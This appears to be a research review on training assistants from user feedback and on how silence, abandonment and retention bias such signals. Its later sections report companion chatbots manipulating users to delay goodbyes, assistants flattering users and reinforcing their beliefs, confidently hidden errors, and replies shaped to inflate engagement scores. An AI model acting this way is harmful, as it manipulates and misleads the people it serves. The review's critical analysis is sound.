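Users who complain often explain what they wanted, which a thumbs-down doesn't show. Liu and colleagues tested whether this information improves a model. They had GPT-4o-mini write new replies to requests whose first replies had drawn complaints, using either the request alone or the request, the first reply and the complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the new replies. For comparison, they also trained the models on new replies to random requests, and with KTO, a method that makes praised replies more likely and criticised replies less likely.

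They evaluated the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions written by people, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which contains longer and harder requests from real users. A language model scored the answers. These are the results for training on WildChat:

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 3.1 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
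| Praised and criticised replies (KTO) | 6.2 | 5.1 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New replies to random requests | 6.2 | 6.0 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New replies to criticised requests, written without the complaint | 6.4 | 5.8 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New replies to criticised requests, written with the complaint | 6.9 | 6.3 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints gave the best results on MT-Bench but much worse results than random requests on WildBench. Training on LMSYS gave similar results, except that random requests also worked best for Mistral on MT-Bench. Most of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model, which required no feedback.

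Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants. A model trained on complaints learns to guess at unstated wishes, which may make it follow clear instructions less closely.

The scoring may also be unfair to replies that use feedback, because an evaluator that isn't shown the feedback can't credit a reply for addressing it. In a separate comparison on WildChat, a reward model scored the reply written in light of the user's complaint above the one written without it in only 9% of cases when given just the original request, and in 44% when also given the complaint.

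In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that this is the main reason complaints have looked unhelpful. So that they knew what needed fixing, they had a large language model insert errors into good replies and write the feedback a user might give. The same model and a small one then revised the replies with or without this feedback. The large model fixed 96% of the errors with feedback and 86% without it, while the small one fixed 78% and 43%. Of real complaints, the large model resolved 89% with feedback and 70% without it, while the small one resolved 53% and 26%.

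In real conversations where only the revision that used feedback had fixed the problem, a strong language model acting as judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. The results with inserted errors are more convincing than those with real complaints. A revision written by a model that has seen the complaint will tend to address it, and on real conversations human annotators agreed only weakly with the automatic check of whether the problem was solved (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the inserted errors).

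Complaints therefore probably contain useful information that benchmarks miss, but it may apply only to the person complaining. In the same 2026 study, a language model judged that only 48% of the feedback should apply to everyone who made the same request. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has given useful feedback, but most people who ask for a pasta recipe don't want a vegan one.

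### WildReward: training on clear opinions

Peng and colleagues used WildChat follow-ups to train a reward model called WildReward. A language model sorted each follow-up into one of five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, with a neutral level in the middle. The researchers instructed it to choose neutral unless there was strong evidence for another level. They then discarded most of the neutral cases and kept about 186,000 examples at the other four levels.

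The reward model learns the order of the levels, numbered 1 to 4. For each reply, it estimates the probability that the user's reaction is above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. The reward is the predicted average level, which equals 1 plus the sum of these probabilities. If they are 90%, 60% and 10%, the reward is 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 2.6.

The researchers made two changes to the labels before training. First, they relabelled a neutral follow-up as positive if it came within two turns of praise and concerned a similar subject, because they assumed that a user who praises one reply probably liked the ones around it. This added about 12,000 positive examples, an increase of 29%. They checked 20 cases by hand and found that 18 fit the assumption, but a sample that small gives only a rough estimate.

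Second, they corrected cases where a user had complained about the assistant rightly refusing a harmful request. There were only 572 of these, or 0.3% of the final dataset. In a test with harmful requests, the smaller version of WildReward preferred the refusal 90% of the time with the corrections and 29% without them. However, the corrections lowered the model's accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a harmless request from 97% to 72%. A few hundred complaints can thus strongly influence what a reward model learns about safety, which makes the praise for improper requests in Liu and colleagues' data more worrying.

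WildReward performed well on several benchmarks. The larger version scored 69.7% on the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore superficial features such as style, while the best of the other models scored 62.8%. The larger version did worse than most of them on the older RewardBench. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with WildReward raised its score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, from 55.7 to 63.5.

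None of these tests shows whether WildReward predicts the satisfaction of users who gave no opinion. The researchers did test it on reactions from held-out WildChat conversations, but they again excluded neutral follow-ups and removed complaints they thought reflected personal taste. Discarding neutral cases is harmless only if the feedback is missing at random, meaning that for similar requests and replies, users who comment are as satisfied as users who don't.

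The labels may also contain opinions that no user expressed. When a follow-up was unclear, the prompt allowed the labelling model to judge the reply's quality and mark a good reply as positive and a poor one as a rejection. This fills some gaps in the log with the labelling model's preferences.

### DRIFT: training on dissatisfaction

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that users give many complaints but little praise. It uses WildFeedback, a set of 88,920 WildChat conversations that GPT-4 labelled. About 12% contained dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction. GPT-4 learned to recognise satisfaction from conversations with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so its labels may reflect how people who use rating buttons express themselves.

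DRIFT turns each complaint into a pair of replies. The reply that drew the complaint becomes the rejected one. The model in training then generates a new reply, usually given the complaint and an instruction to improve, and this becomes the chosen one. DRIFT trains the model on these pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), then repeats the process with the updated model.

DPO compares the model being trained with a frozen earlier copy. Let a be the logarithm of the trained model's probability of writing the chosen reply divided by the copy's, and let b be the same quantity for the rejected reply. Training minimises −log σ(β(a − b)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as the trained model favours the chosen reply over the rejected one more strongly than the copy does.

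Nobody checks that the chosen reply, which is the model's new attempt, is better than the reply the user complained about. The method assumes that it usually is, which is plausible when the model is stronger than the one that wrote the logged reply.

The method raised the WildBench score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 from 48.7 to 51.7 for the 7-billion-parameter version and from 55.1 to 58.4 for the 14-billion-parameter version. A rival method called SPIN, which used the replies that satisfied users as its chosen examples, lowered the smaller model's score to 37.9 after two rounds.

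This comparison does not show that complaints are more useful than praise. Wang, Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on UltraFeedback, a dataset scored by GPT-4 with no user feedback. SPIN did even worse there, but DRIFT raised the larger model's score to 59.3, slightly higher than with real complaints. The benefit may come mainly from pairing a fresh reply with a weaker old one, whether or not a user complained about the old one.

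DRIFT discards the neutral conversations, which make up more than 80% of the data, and uses satisfied ones only for 491 pairs in which a revised reply turned a complaint into satisfaction. It never estimates an average satisfaction rate, so it avoids the error that the imbalance between complaints and praise would cause in such an estimate. But selection still determines the model's training examples, which include many failures that users mention and none that they don't notice or don't report. In Potts and Sudhof's study of WildChat, most failures went unreported.

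### Rewrites and inferred preferences

Jin and colleagues tried to learn both from users who comment and from requests that get no comment. Their first method resembles DRIFT. When a user repeats a request with feedback, a model rewrites its earlier reply using the feedback, and the researchers train it to prefer the rewrite to the original. They also have a model summarise each user's general preferences from past messages, such as a liking for statistics, and include this summary in training.

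Their second method uses requests without any follow-up. The model writes 64 replies to each request, and an existing reward model scores them using the summary of the user's preferences. The highest- and lowest-scoring replies form a training pair. This method uses turns that WildReward and DRIFT mostly discard, but the judgement comes from the reward model. The method also assumes that what a user said in other conversations shows what they would have liked in this one.

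The method also excludes people who are mostly silent. The researchers kept only users with 3 to 100 conversations, because a summary needs some history and very heavy users are often automated programs. They also used a language model to select users who gave meaningful feedback, so the method fills in missing opinions only for people who express opinions elsewhere.

The researchers did not want to train on text from OpenAI's models, so they replaced the original replies with new ones from Llama 3.1 8B. However, the users' comments were about the original replies. If a user asked ChatGPT for more detail and Llama's reply was already detailed, the training pair would wrongly label Llama's reply as too brief.

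The researchers asked OpenAI's o3 model to judge, as each user might, whether new replies were better than ChatGPT's original ones. Llama won 32.5% of these comparisons before training and 52.0% after training on replies rewritten using the feedback. It won 46.3% when trained on replies rewritten without the feedback, so the feedback accounts for roughly 6 of the 20 points gained. The test covered 100 users with at least ten conversations and substantial feedback, whom the method probably suits best.

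Much of the improvement also depended on filtering. Without it, training on rewrites improved the score by only 2.5 points. The filter removed rewrites that the reward model scored lower than the original, along with pairs that seemed to come from poor requests. If the reward model undervalues unusual preferences, the filter will remove rewrites that reflect them, even though users asked for those changes.

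Jin et al. and Peng et al. both found that feedback from many users works better than the same amount from a few. In Jin et al.'s experiment, a model trained on data from 1,268 users beat one trained on an equal amount from ten. This suggests that a company should limit how much any one person contributes to the training data. Such a limit would make the data more representative of people who give feedback, but it would still leave out people who give none.

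### Mouse and eye movements

Users who say nothing still scroll, pause and move the mouse. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tested whether these movements show which replies people like. They paid 59 online workers to ask language models 1,336 questions about topics the workers had chosen. About ten times a second, the researchers' website recorded the mouse's position and estimated from the webcam where the worker was looking. The workers also rated every reply or said which of two replies they preferred.

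The researchers turned the recordings into measurements such as how long a worker spent on a reply and how far they read, and trained a simple model to predict which of two replies the worker preferred. Models given only the text were right about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Adding mouse and eye movements raised this to 64%. Eye movements alone gave 61% and mouse movements alone gave 63%, which is convenient because websites can record mouse movements without a camera.

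The 64% figure may be slightly too high because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful measurements by looking at all the data, including the questions they later used for testing. Accuracy was 61% with every measurement included.

They also used the predictions to train eight small language models with a version of DPO, and another language model scored the results from 1 to 10. Predictions based on mouse movements improved the average score by 0.35, compared with 0.12 for predictions based on text and 0.11 for the workers' stated preferences. These scores don't show that mouse movements indicate preferences more accurately than workers' own statements, because the researchers used a different training method for the stated preferences, which came without a measure of confidence.

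Mouse data could reduce selection bias because it covers nearly everyone who reads a reply, giving an analyst a weak signal about silent users instead of none. That signal would need checking with ordinary silent users, because the workers in this study had to spend at least 90 seconds in each conversation and rate every reply before asking another question. The researchers also removed 24 workers who had written poor summaries of their conversations.

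To apply the results to a real product, an analyst must assume, perhaps wrongly, that the same movements mean the same thing when nobody has to give a rating. A worker who lingers over a reply may like it, while a programmer may be looking for a bug. The signal also depends on the design of the page. Chang and colleagues found that the mouse followed the eyes closely for long replies, which readers had to scroll through, but only weakly for short ones.

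A company could test the assumption by asking a random sample of users for ratings and comparing these with their mouse movements, as long as most of them respond. It would also need users' consent, and the researchers warn that their work might encourage companies to track people without it. Mouse data is least informative about users who leave within seconds, because those who found the answer at a glance and those who gave up at once both make almost no movements to analyse.

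## Users who stop replying or do not return

Most conversations contain no follow-up. Only about 41% of WildChat conversations have more than one turn, and Zhao and colleagues found that only 3.7% have more than ten. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the average conversation has two turns, while the average conversation containing feedback has 5.5, according to Don-Yehiya and colleagues. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because feedback cannot appear before the second turn. Even so, a study of follow-ups mostly covers long conversations.

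Conversations that people choose to share are longer. *ShareChat* (2025) describes 142,808 of them from five chatbot platforms. Their median length is two turns, compared with one in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. People probably don't often share a chat in which they asked one question and gave up.

### What a last message can mean

A user who stops replying may have gotten the answer, given up, been called away, or carried on somewhere the log doesn't show. Liang, Agarwal and Cheruku (2026), in *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently*, report that users of the assistant in Adobe Express, a design tool, appeared to abandon 59.5% of chat sessions in August 2026. That figure is too high, because when someone leaves the chat and exports the design they made there, the software records the export under a different session.

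Some systems treat these exits as failures. *TRACE*, a system for finding faults in AI agents that Zhao, Misra and Pandey (2026) developed at Amazon, lists session abandonment as an explicit sign of dissatisfaction, alongside a thumbs-down. An analyst could also make the opposite assumption, that people who leave without complaining are content. Either rule can pick the wrong assistant. Suppose three assistants each serve 1,000 users:

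| | Leave with their answer | Give up and leave | Total exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant 1 | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| Assistant 2 | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Assistant 3 | 200 | 500 | 700 |

Assistant 1 gives the most people an answer and frustrates the fewest. But Assistant 2 looks best if every exit counts as a failure, and Assistant 3 looks best if every exit counts as a success.

Liang and colleagues recommend a separate category for outcomes with no evidence of success or failure. This avoids counting those outcomes as either one, but it leaves the analyst with a large group of unknowns.

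### Do bad replies make real users leave?

Comparing how often users leave after good and bad replies is difficult because hard requests produce more bad replies and may also attract more persistent users. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, avoided this problem for refusals. Because language models generate text partly at random, the same model may refuse one request and answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared how often users in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M sent another message after a refusal and after an answer.

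The study included 13 reasonably precise comparisons, each covering one model in one set of conversations. In seven, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4. The other six showed no clear effect, though one estimate pointed towards more messages after a refusal, which Kireyev attributes to persistent users retrying the request.

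These estimates assume that similar requests with similar risk scores don't differ in another way that affects both refusals and exits. A phrase meant to get around the model's safety training could violate this assumption if people who use such phrases are also unusually persistent.

The estimates also understate how many people give up. Suppose 60% of users leave after an answer, nearly all of them satisfied, and 65% leave after a refusal, nearly all of them without getting what they wanted. The refusal lowers the chance of another message by only five percentage points, even though most of the refused users gave up.

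### What simulated users do before leaving

Researchers can also have a language model play the user and record why it leaves. In *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested seven assistants this way on 1,000 requests adapted from the logs of a Chinese chatbot. After each reply, the simulated user decided whether to continue and rated its own state, including progress towards its goal, from 1 to 5.

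The assistants resolved 31% to 41% of conversations, and the simulated users abandoned 1.6% to 4.7%. The two rates were nearly uncorrelated across assistants (0.106). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, had a middling resolution rate but the highest abandonment rate. But with only seven assistants, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about −0.70 to 0.80, which doesn't rule out a strong relationship in either direction.

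Abandoned conversations ended with average progress scores between 1.3 and 1.7, even though the simulated users still found the replies fairly easy to follow. Assistants that routinely offered further help also had more conversations end early. Hong and colleagues caution that this may reflect how the simulator ends conversations.

*RealWorldShop* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested shopping assistants with a simulated customer. A second model scored each finished conversation from 0 to 2 on several skills. The average score for keeping track of what the customer had said was 0.23 in conversations the customer left early and 0.98 in the others. The average scores for asking clarifying questions were closer, at 1.25 and 1.43.

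Those scores alone don't show that forgetting causes exits, since the scoring model's input included how each conversation ended. A separate experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers built their own shopping assistant and removed its components one at a time. Removing the component that tracks the customer's needs raised early exits from 9% to 22%, the largest increase for any component.

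Simulated customers who were impatient, sceptical or focused on efficiency left early in 27% to 32% of conversations, compared with 12% to 19% for more tolerant ones. If real shoppers behave similarly, completed conversations will over-represent patient people. But the researchers wrote those styles into the simulator's instructions, so the figures are weak evidence of how much real shoppers differ.

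### Can a user's words reveal dissatisfaction?

An analyst might try to infer why a user left from their earlier messages. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested how well such messages reveal dissatisfaction, using 107 real ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% came directly after such a reply.

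The researchers scored each method by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is roughly its average precision as it flags more messages. Random guessing would score 17.8%. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored about 26% when it read the user's message, and the best method, a small trained model, scored 33%. That model scored 32% when it read only the assistant's reply, so the user's words added little.

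Some dissatisfied users abruptly change how they write. One user who had asked for an Instagram profile text replied to the assistant's attempt with just "SHORTER". One method improved from 20% to 33% when it compared a message with the user's previous one.

Even if these methods worked perfectly, they would not explain why users leave, because they rely on a message written after the reply, and the last reply in a conversation has none.

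### The hazard of leaving

An analyst who can't tell why people leave can still measure when they do. The *hazard* of leaving after reply t is the probability that a user who has received reply t never answers it:

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

Here T is the number of replies the user receives before leaving. The share of conversations still going after reply t is the *survival curve*:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

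In WildChat, about 59% of conversations end after the first reply. The share that continue falls from 41% after one reply to 3.7% after ten, so an average of about 23% of the remaining conversations end after each of the next nine replies.

This drop can occur even if nobody becomes more committed as they chat. Suppose half of users have an 80% chance of leaving after any reply and the other half have a 20% chance. The overall hazard falls from 50% after the first reply to 32% after the second and 24% after the third, because the users more likely to leave make up a shrinking share of those who remain.

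To estimate the hazard, the analyst divides the number of users who left after a reply by the number whose decision to leave or continue is in the log. The second number excludes censored conversations, here meaning those still open when the company exported the log.

| Reply | Conversations that reached it | Still open at export | Decision known | User left | Hazard | Survival curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
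| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 500 | 100 | 400 | 120 | 30% | 35% |
| 3 | 280 | 80 | 200 | 40 | 20% | 28% |

This is essentially the Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive. An analyst who counted the open conversations as exits would conclude that 160 of the 1,000 users, or 16%, continued after the third reply, but 28% is a better estimate. The method assumes that users in the open conversations would have behaved like the others. This is reasonable if the conversations were cut off by an arbitrary export date, but less so if they were cut off by a message limit that mostly affects heavy users.

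The analyst also has to decide how long a user must be silent before counting as gone. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) studied Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, and treated a session as over after 45 minutes without activity. Yet 42% to 51% of users, depending on the tool, later reopened an old report, typically after four to six hours, so many apparent exits were pauses.

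### Comparing tasks, users and replies

To see what affects the hazard, an analyst can make a table with one row per reply, record whether the user left after it, and fit a logistic regression:

log(h / (1 − h)) = α(t) + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

The term α(t) lets the hazard vary with the number of replies so far. The x's are facts known before the user decides whether to leave, such as the task, how often the person has used the product, and a rating of the latest reply. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this model to study when AI agents end an episode, but it applies equally to people leaving a chat. If a poor reply has a coefficient of 0.7, it doubles the odds of leaving, which would raise the hazard from 20% to 33%.

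The effect of a poor reply may depend on the task and the user, as in these invented figures:

| | Leave after a good reply | Leave after a poor reply |
|---|---|---|
| New user, factual question | 70% | 60% |
| New user, coding task | 30% | 45% |
| Regular user, coding task | 25% | 27% |

People with a factual question leave less often after a poor reply than after a good one, because they still need the answer. New users with a coding task leave more often after a poor reply, which suggests that some give up. The quality of the reply hardly affects how often regular users leave.

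A higher hazard makes a survival curve drop more steeply. Among new users with coding tasks, 34% would remain after three good replies, compared with 17% after three poor ones. Follow-ups from these users will therefore under-represent bad experiences, while those from regular users will represent them fairly well.

The analyst should rate each reply as it arrives rather than sort whole conversations by whether they contain a bad reply. Long conversations have more chances to include one, so sorting this way could make bad replies appear to keep people talking.

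A hazard also combines different reasons for leaving. If 30% of users leave because they have their answer and 10% because they give up, the hazard is 40%, as it would be if the numbers were reversed. A flatter curve therefore doesn't prove that an assistant is better, especially since some assistants keep users from leaving sooner by ending every reply with a question. The hazard is more useful for showing which conversations are missing, and analysts can use it to calculate weights that partly correct for the missing data.

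### Users who don't come back

Dissatisfied users may finish a conversation and never start another. Haddad and colleagues found that 10% of first-time Asta users who encountered an error returned, compared with 53% of those whose first attempt succeeded. At those rates, if 100 users encountered an error and 100 succeeded, 63 would return, and only 10 of them (16%) would have encountered an error.

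Return rates fell less after milder failures. Users returned after 62.3% of the reports that a language model judged high quality and 54.7% of those it judged low quality. Neither comparison is an experiment, so differences between users or their questions may explain part of each gap. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would not have revealed these losses, since users rated fewer than 2% of reports.

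An experiment in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) provides stronger evidence that an assistant's behaviour affects whether people return. A new version of the assistant raised the share of users who came back within a week by 2.6 percentage points. Time spent in conversation didn't change, and complaints fell by too little to rule out chance, so a company that tracked only those two measures would have missed the improvement.

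Small observational studies can easily mislead. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) analysed the full chat histories of 36 American undergraduates. Students used ChatGPT less in the week after they expressed frustration or reworded failed requests. The strongest predictor of heavier use was an apology from ChatGPT. The paper presents this as evidence that repairing an error keeps people engaged, but ChatGPT usually apologises after someone has objected, so apologies may just identify students who argue instead of leaving.

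The study also used a survival model to predict how long students kept using ChatGPT. In that model, inconsistent answers were associated with a 99% lower risk of stopping. This is hard to believe, and students who used ChatGPT for longer may have had more time to encounter such answers. The model had 23 predictors for 36 people. It also treated the end of each donated history as the moment the student stopped, when the histories of students who kept using ChatGPT should have been treated as censored.

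### Users who stay but ask for less

People can also keep using a product but stop asking for the things it does badly. In interviews for *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025), Chinese middle-school students said that after a run of poor answers they tended to ask fewer questions of that kind, rather than lose trust in the chatbot as a whole. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, participants expected to change how they use AI in 8.7% of responses to a factual mistake and 15.5% of responses to a hallucination (invented information).

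Retention figures don't show when users return but send fewer of the requests that the assistant handles poorly. Suppose 1,000 users each send five coding and five writing requests a month, and the assistant satisfies 40% of the coding requests and 90% of the writing requests. Overall satisfaction is 65%. The next month, everyone returns, but they send only two coding requests each. Overall satisfaction rises to 76%, although the rates for coding and writing haven't changed.

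People may change what they ask because they are learning to use a tool, rather than because they have given up on requests it handles badly. As Asta users gained experience, broad exploratory questions fell from 61% to 53% of their queries, even though Asta's paper-search tool handled such questions relatively well. Haddad and colleagues concluded that people were learning to ask more specific questions. To distinguish learning from giving up, a company can check whether the same person is less likely to repeat a type of request after it fails than after it succeeds.

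### How retraining can compound the loss

When a company repeatedly retrains a model on data from its remaining users, a small imbalance between groups of users can become a large one. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) analysed this problem in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, using speech recognition as an example. People whose accents the software handles badly tend to leave, so the next version learns from fewer recordings of those accents and may handle them even worse.

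In their model, the number of users in each group changes from one round of training to the next as follows:

users next round = users now × share who stay + new users

The share of a group's users who stay falls as the group's average error, or loss, rises. Each round, the company picks the version with the lowest average loss over its current users.

To adapt one of their examples to chat, suppose an assistant must use a single reply length, on a scale from −1 (short) to +1 (long). Half of its users want −1 and half want +1. A user's loss is the squared distance from the length they want, and the share who stay is e^(−loss). At a length of 0, everyone has a loss of 1, and 37% of each group stays.

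Suppose that, by chance, people who want long replies make up 55% of users. The best average length becomes 0.1, so 44% of the people who want long replies stay, compared with 30% of those who want short ones. The majority grows, and the next version of the assistant moves further towards its preference. Eventually the assistant serves only people who want long replies, even though equal numbers of both groups keep joining.

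Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated two groups of the same size that a classifier initially served equally well. Random fluctuations caused one group to supply slightly less data, and after 500 rounds it supplied almost none.

The feedback loop escalates when improving the assistant for one group makes it much worse for the other and users react strongly to quality. The conflict between groups is smaller if the assistant can adjust the length of its replies to each person. Developers also train on data from paid annotators, which doesn't shrink when users leave.

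As a remedy, Hashimoto and colleagues propose training for the worst plausible mix of users instead of the current mix. This gives more weight to examples with a high loss. The developer needs to know the smallest share of users that a group worth protecting might make up, but not who belongs to which group. In a text autocomplete task with paid online workers, the method made minority users more satisfied than ordinary training did.

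When applied to chat logs, the method can give more weight to a recorded complaint but not to a user who left without making one. It may also amplify mislabelled or unreasonable complaints, since these tend to have a high loss too.

Later theoretical work, *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019), shows that the right remedy depends on why people leave. Giving every group the same loss preserves the mix of users if loss drives them away, but it may not if they leave for another reason, such as slow replies. On Asta's paper-search tool, the share of users who never came back rose by about a tenth when results took more than a minute.

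The Asta figures support the first step of the loop, in which people leave after bad experiences. The autocomplete experiment offers some support for the second, in which a model trained on data from the remaining users serves the minority worse. Neither study follows a deployed chat assistant through repeated retraining, so the size of the effect in such assistants is uncertain. A company could check for the loop each time it retrains by comparing each group's share of new users with its share of the training data. If a group's share of the data keeps shrinking while its share of new users holds steady, and the assistant is getting worse at that group's requests, the loop is probably happening.

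## How the assistant's replies change the follow-ups

A reply affects both how satisfied users are and what they write next. A score based on follow-ups can therefore improve because new replies change what users write, even if users are no more satisfied.

Suppose two versions of an assistant each give 1,000 replies and satisfy 700 users. The only difference is that version 2 ends every reply with a question, so more of its satisfied users write back.

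| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users who write again | 140 of 700 | 350 of 700 |
| Dissatisfied users who write again | 150 of 300 | 150 of 300 |
| Complaints | 120 | 120 |
| Replies that get a follow-up | 29% | 50% |
| Follow-ups that complain | 120/290 = 41% | 120/500 = 24% |
| Replies that draw a complaint | 12% | 12% |

Version 2 seems more engaging and seems to annoy fewer people, although users are equally satisfied with both versions. Dividing the number of complaints by the number of replies instead of follow-ups avoids the error here, but only because the question didn't change the behavior of dissatisfied users.

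Other habits move the scores in different directions:

| What the reply does | Share of replies with a follow-up | Share of replies that draw a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Ends with a question | Usually rises | Changes little |
| Asks for clarification | Rises | May seem to rise, if a classifier mistakes the user's answer for a correction |
| Gives only part of the answer | Rises | Rises if users object, but not if they just ask for the rest |
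| Flatters the user | Probably rises | Falls |
| Refuses | Falls or changes little | May rise |
| Hides an error | Falls, because the user sees nothing to fix | Falls |

### Questions and unfinished answers

When an assistant asks for clarification, the user has to reply to get any help. A score that counts follow-ups as engagement therefore favours asking over answering, while a score based on complaints may discourage asking. Don-Yehiya and colleagues classify rephrased requests such as "By house, I mean apartments" as negative feedback, but a user could send the same words in answer to "What kind of house?" A classifier that ignores the assistant's question would penalise the assistant for asking it.

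A partial answer also forces another turn. Someone who asked for ten examples and got three may write "continue", which looks like interest. Hong and colleagues built their benchmark from chatbot sessions in which users had given explicit negative feedback. Even these users tried to recover from the problem more often (39.7% of the final cases) than they complained in words (11.5%).

Offering more help at the end of a reply doesn't necessarily prolong the conversation. Hong and colleagues tested seven assistants with simulated users and found that routine offers to continue correlated with early termination, with a coefficient of 0.83. Claude Opus 4.8 ended 66.7% of its first replies with such an offer, compared with 35.2% for the next-highest assistant. It had the most abandoned conversations (47 of 1,000) but also the most satisfied exits (152), so users who left early were often satisfied.

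With only seven assistants, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.97, and one unusual assistant may account for much of the correlation. The simulator's stopping rules may also explain it, so a company should test the link with real users by randomly removing the closing offer from otherwise identical replies.

### Replies that delay a goodbye

Companion apps provide clearer evidence that a reply can prolong a conversation without pleasing the user. Their chatbots act as friends or romantic partners, and most of the apps earn more when users stay longer.

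In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) began by measuring how often people say goodbye to a chatbot. People did so in 23.2% of conversations with the early chatbot Cleverbot, 11.5% with the wellness companion Flourish, and 11.8% in an earlier experiment with a GPT-4 companion. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, so an app that reacts to them mostly affects its more engaged users.

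The researchers then tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a scripted goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were emotionally manipulative by the researchers' definition, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, produced none. Real users may encounter such replies more or less often, because the test goodbyes were scripted and came after a short chat.

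To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 paid participants chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. The companion answered with a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

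| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Says there is one more thing to tell the user | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Protests that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

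All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than the plain one, but enjoyment did not explain the difference. The "one more thing" reply worked by making people curious, and with all five, anger accounted for some of the extra messages. In another experiment, the "one more thing" reply raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but left expected enjoyment at about 57.

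The researchers also read 250 conversations in which participants had kept writing. About 75% of these participants repeated that they were leaving, 43% replied politely, and only 15% reacted negatively. A second goodbye would count as a success under an engagement score, and a sentiment classifier would detect more courtesy than annoyance.

Measuring whether people return would probably detect the more aggressive replies, since they made people want to quit. It might miss the "one more thing" reply, which prolonged conversations the most without significantly raising the intention to quit. However, participants were stating their intentions about an imaginary app, and people may behave differently with one they use every day.

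### Flattery, refusals and hidden errors

Flattery can raise the follow-up rate and lower the complaint rate. *Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for cases where the assistant might distort a user's beliefs. The assistant most often did this by validating what the user already thought. Users typically sought this validation and built on it, and in most groups of such conversations the beliefs became more elaborate. Their messages included "you've opened my eyes", which a classifier would label as praise.

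Severe cases were rare, at 0.076% of conversations. The study can't show that validation kept these people talking, since someone looking for agreement might have continued with any assistant.

Refusals tend to lower scores even when they are right. In Kireyev's comparisons, a refusal either reduced the chance of another message or had no clear effect. Users also praise assistants for complying with improper requests. Peng and colleagues correct for justified refusals by asking a language model whether the request was harmful. This addresses only part of the problem, because an assistant may also refuse a harmless question when it doesn't know the answer.

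Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested how people react when an AI declines to answer. They showed 599 participants correct answers, invented answers and, in most groups, refusals, over 18 interactions. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then invented ones, then refusals, even though they rated the invented answers less accurate than the correct ones. A model trained on these satisfaction ratings would learn to guess instead of refusing when it lacks the correct answer.

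Explaining the refusal helped when refusals were infrequent but not when they were frequent. Participants also didn't consider an assistant's other answers more accurate when it refused some questions, so its caution didn't make them trust it more. But they weren't relying on the answers for anything important, and people later harmed by a wrong answer may judge that caution differently.

Users don't complain about errors they don't notice, so a hidden error lowers the complaint rate. In their WildChat study, Potts and Sudhof describe a common pattern they call the confidence trap, in which the assistant states something false with complete confidence and the user accepts it. This pattern was more common than all the failures that users visibly noticed combined, which made up 12% of the total.

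Hong and colleagues' benchmark shows a similar imbalance. Factual errors account for only 6.8% of its cases, even though the cases come from sessions with explicit negative feedback. Excessive length, misunderstood requests and incomplete answers together account for 63.8%. Factual errors may be rarer, but users can also see that a reply is too long without knowing the right answer.

### Training on what users reward

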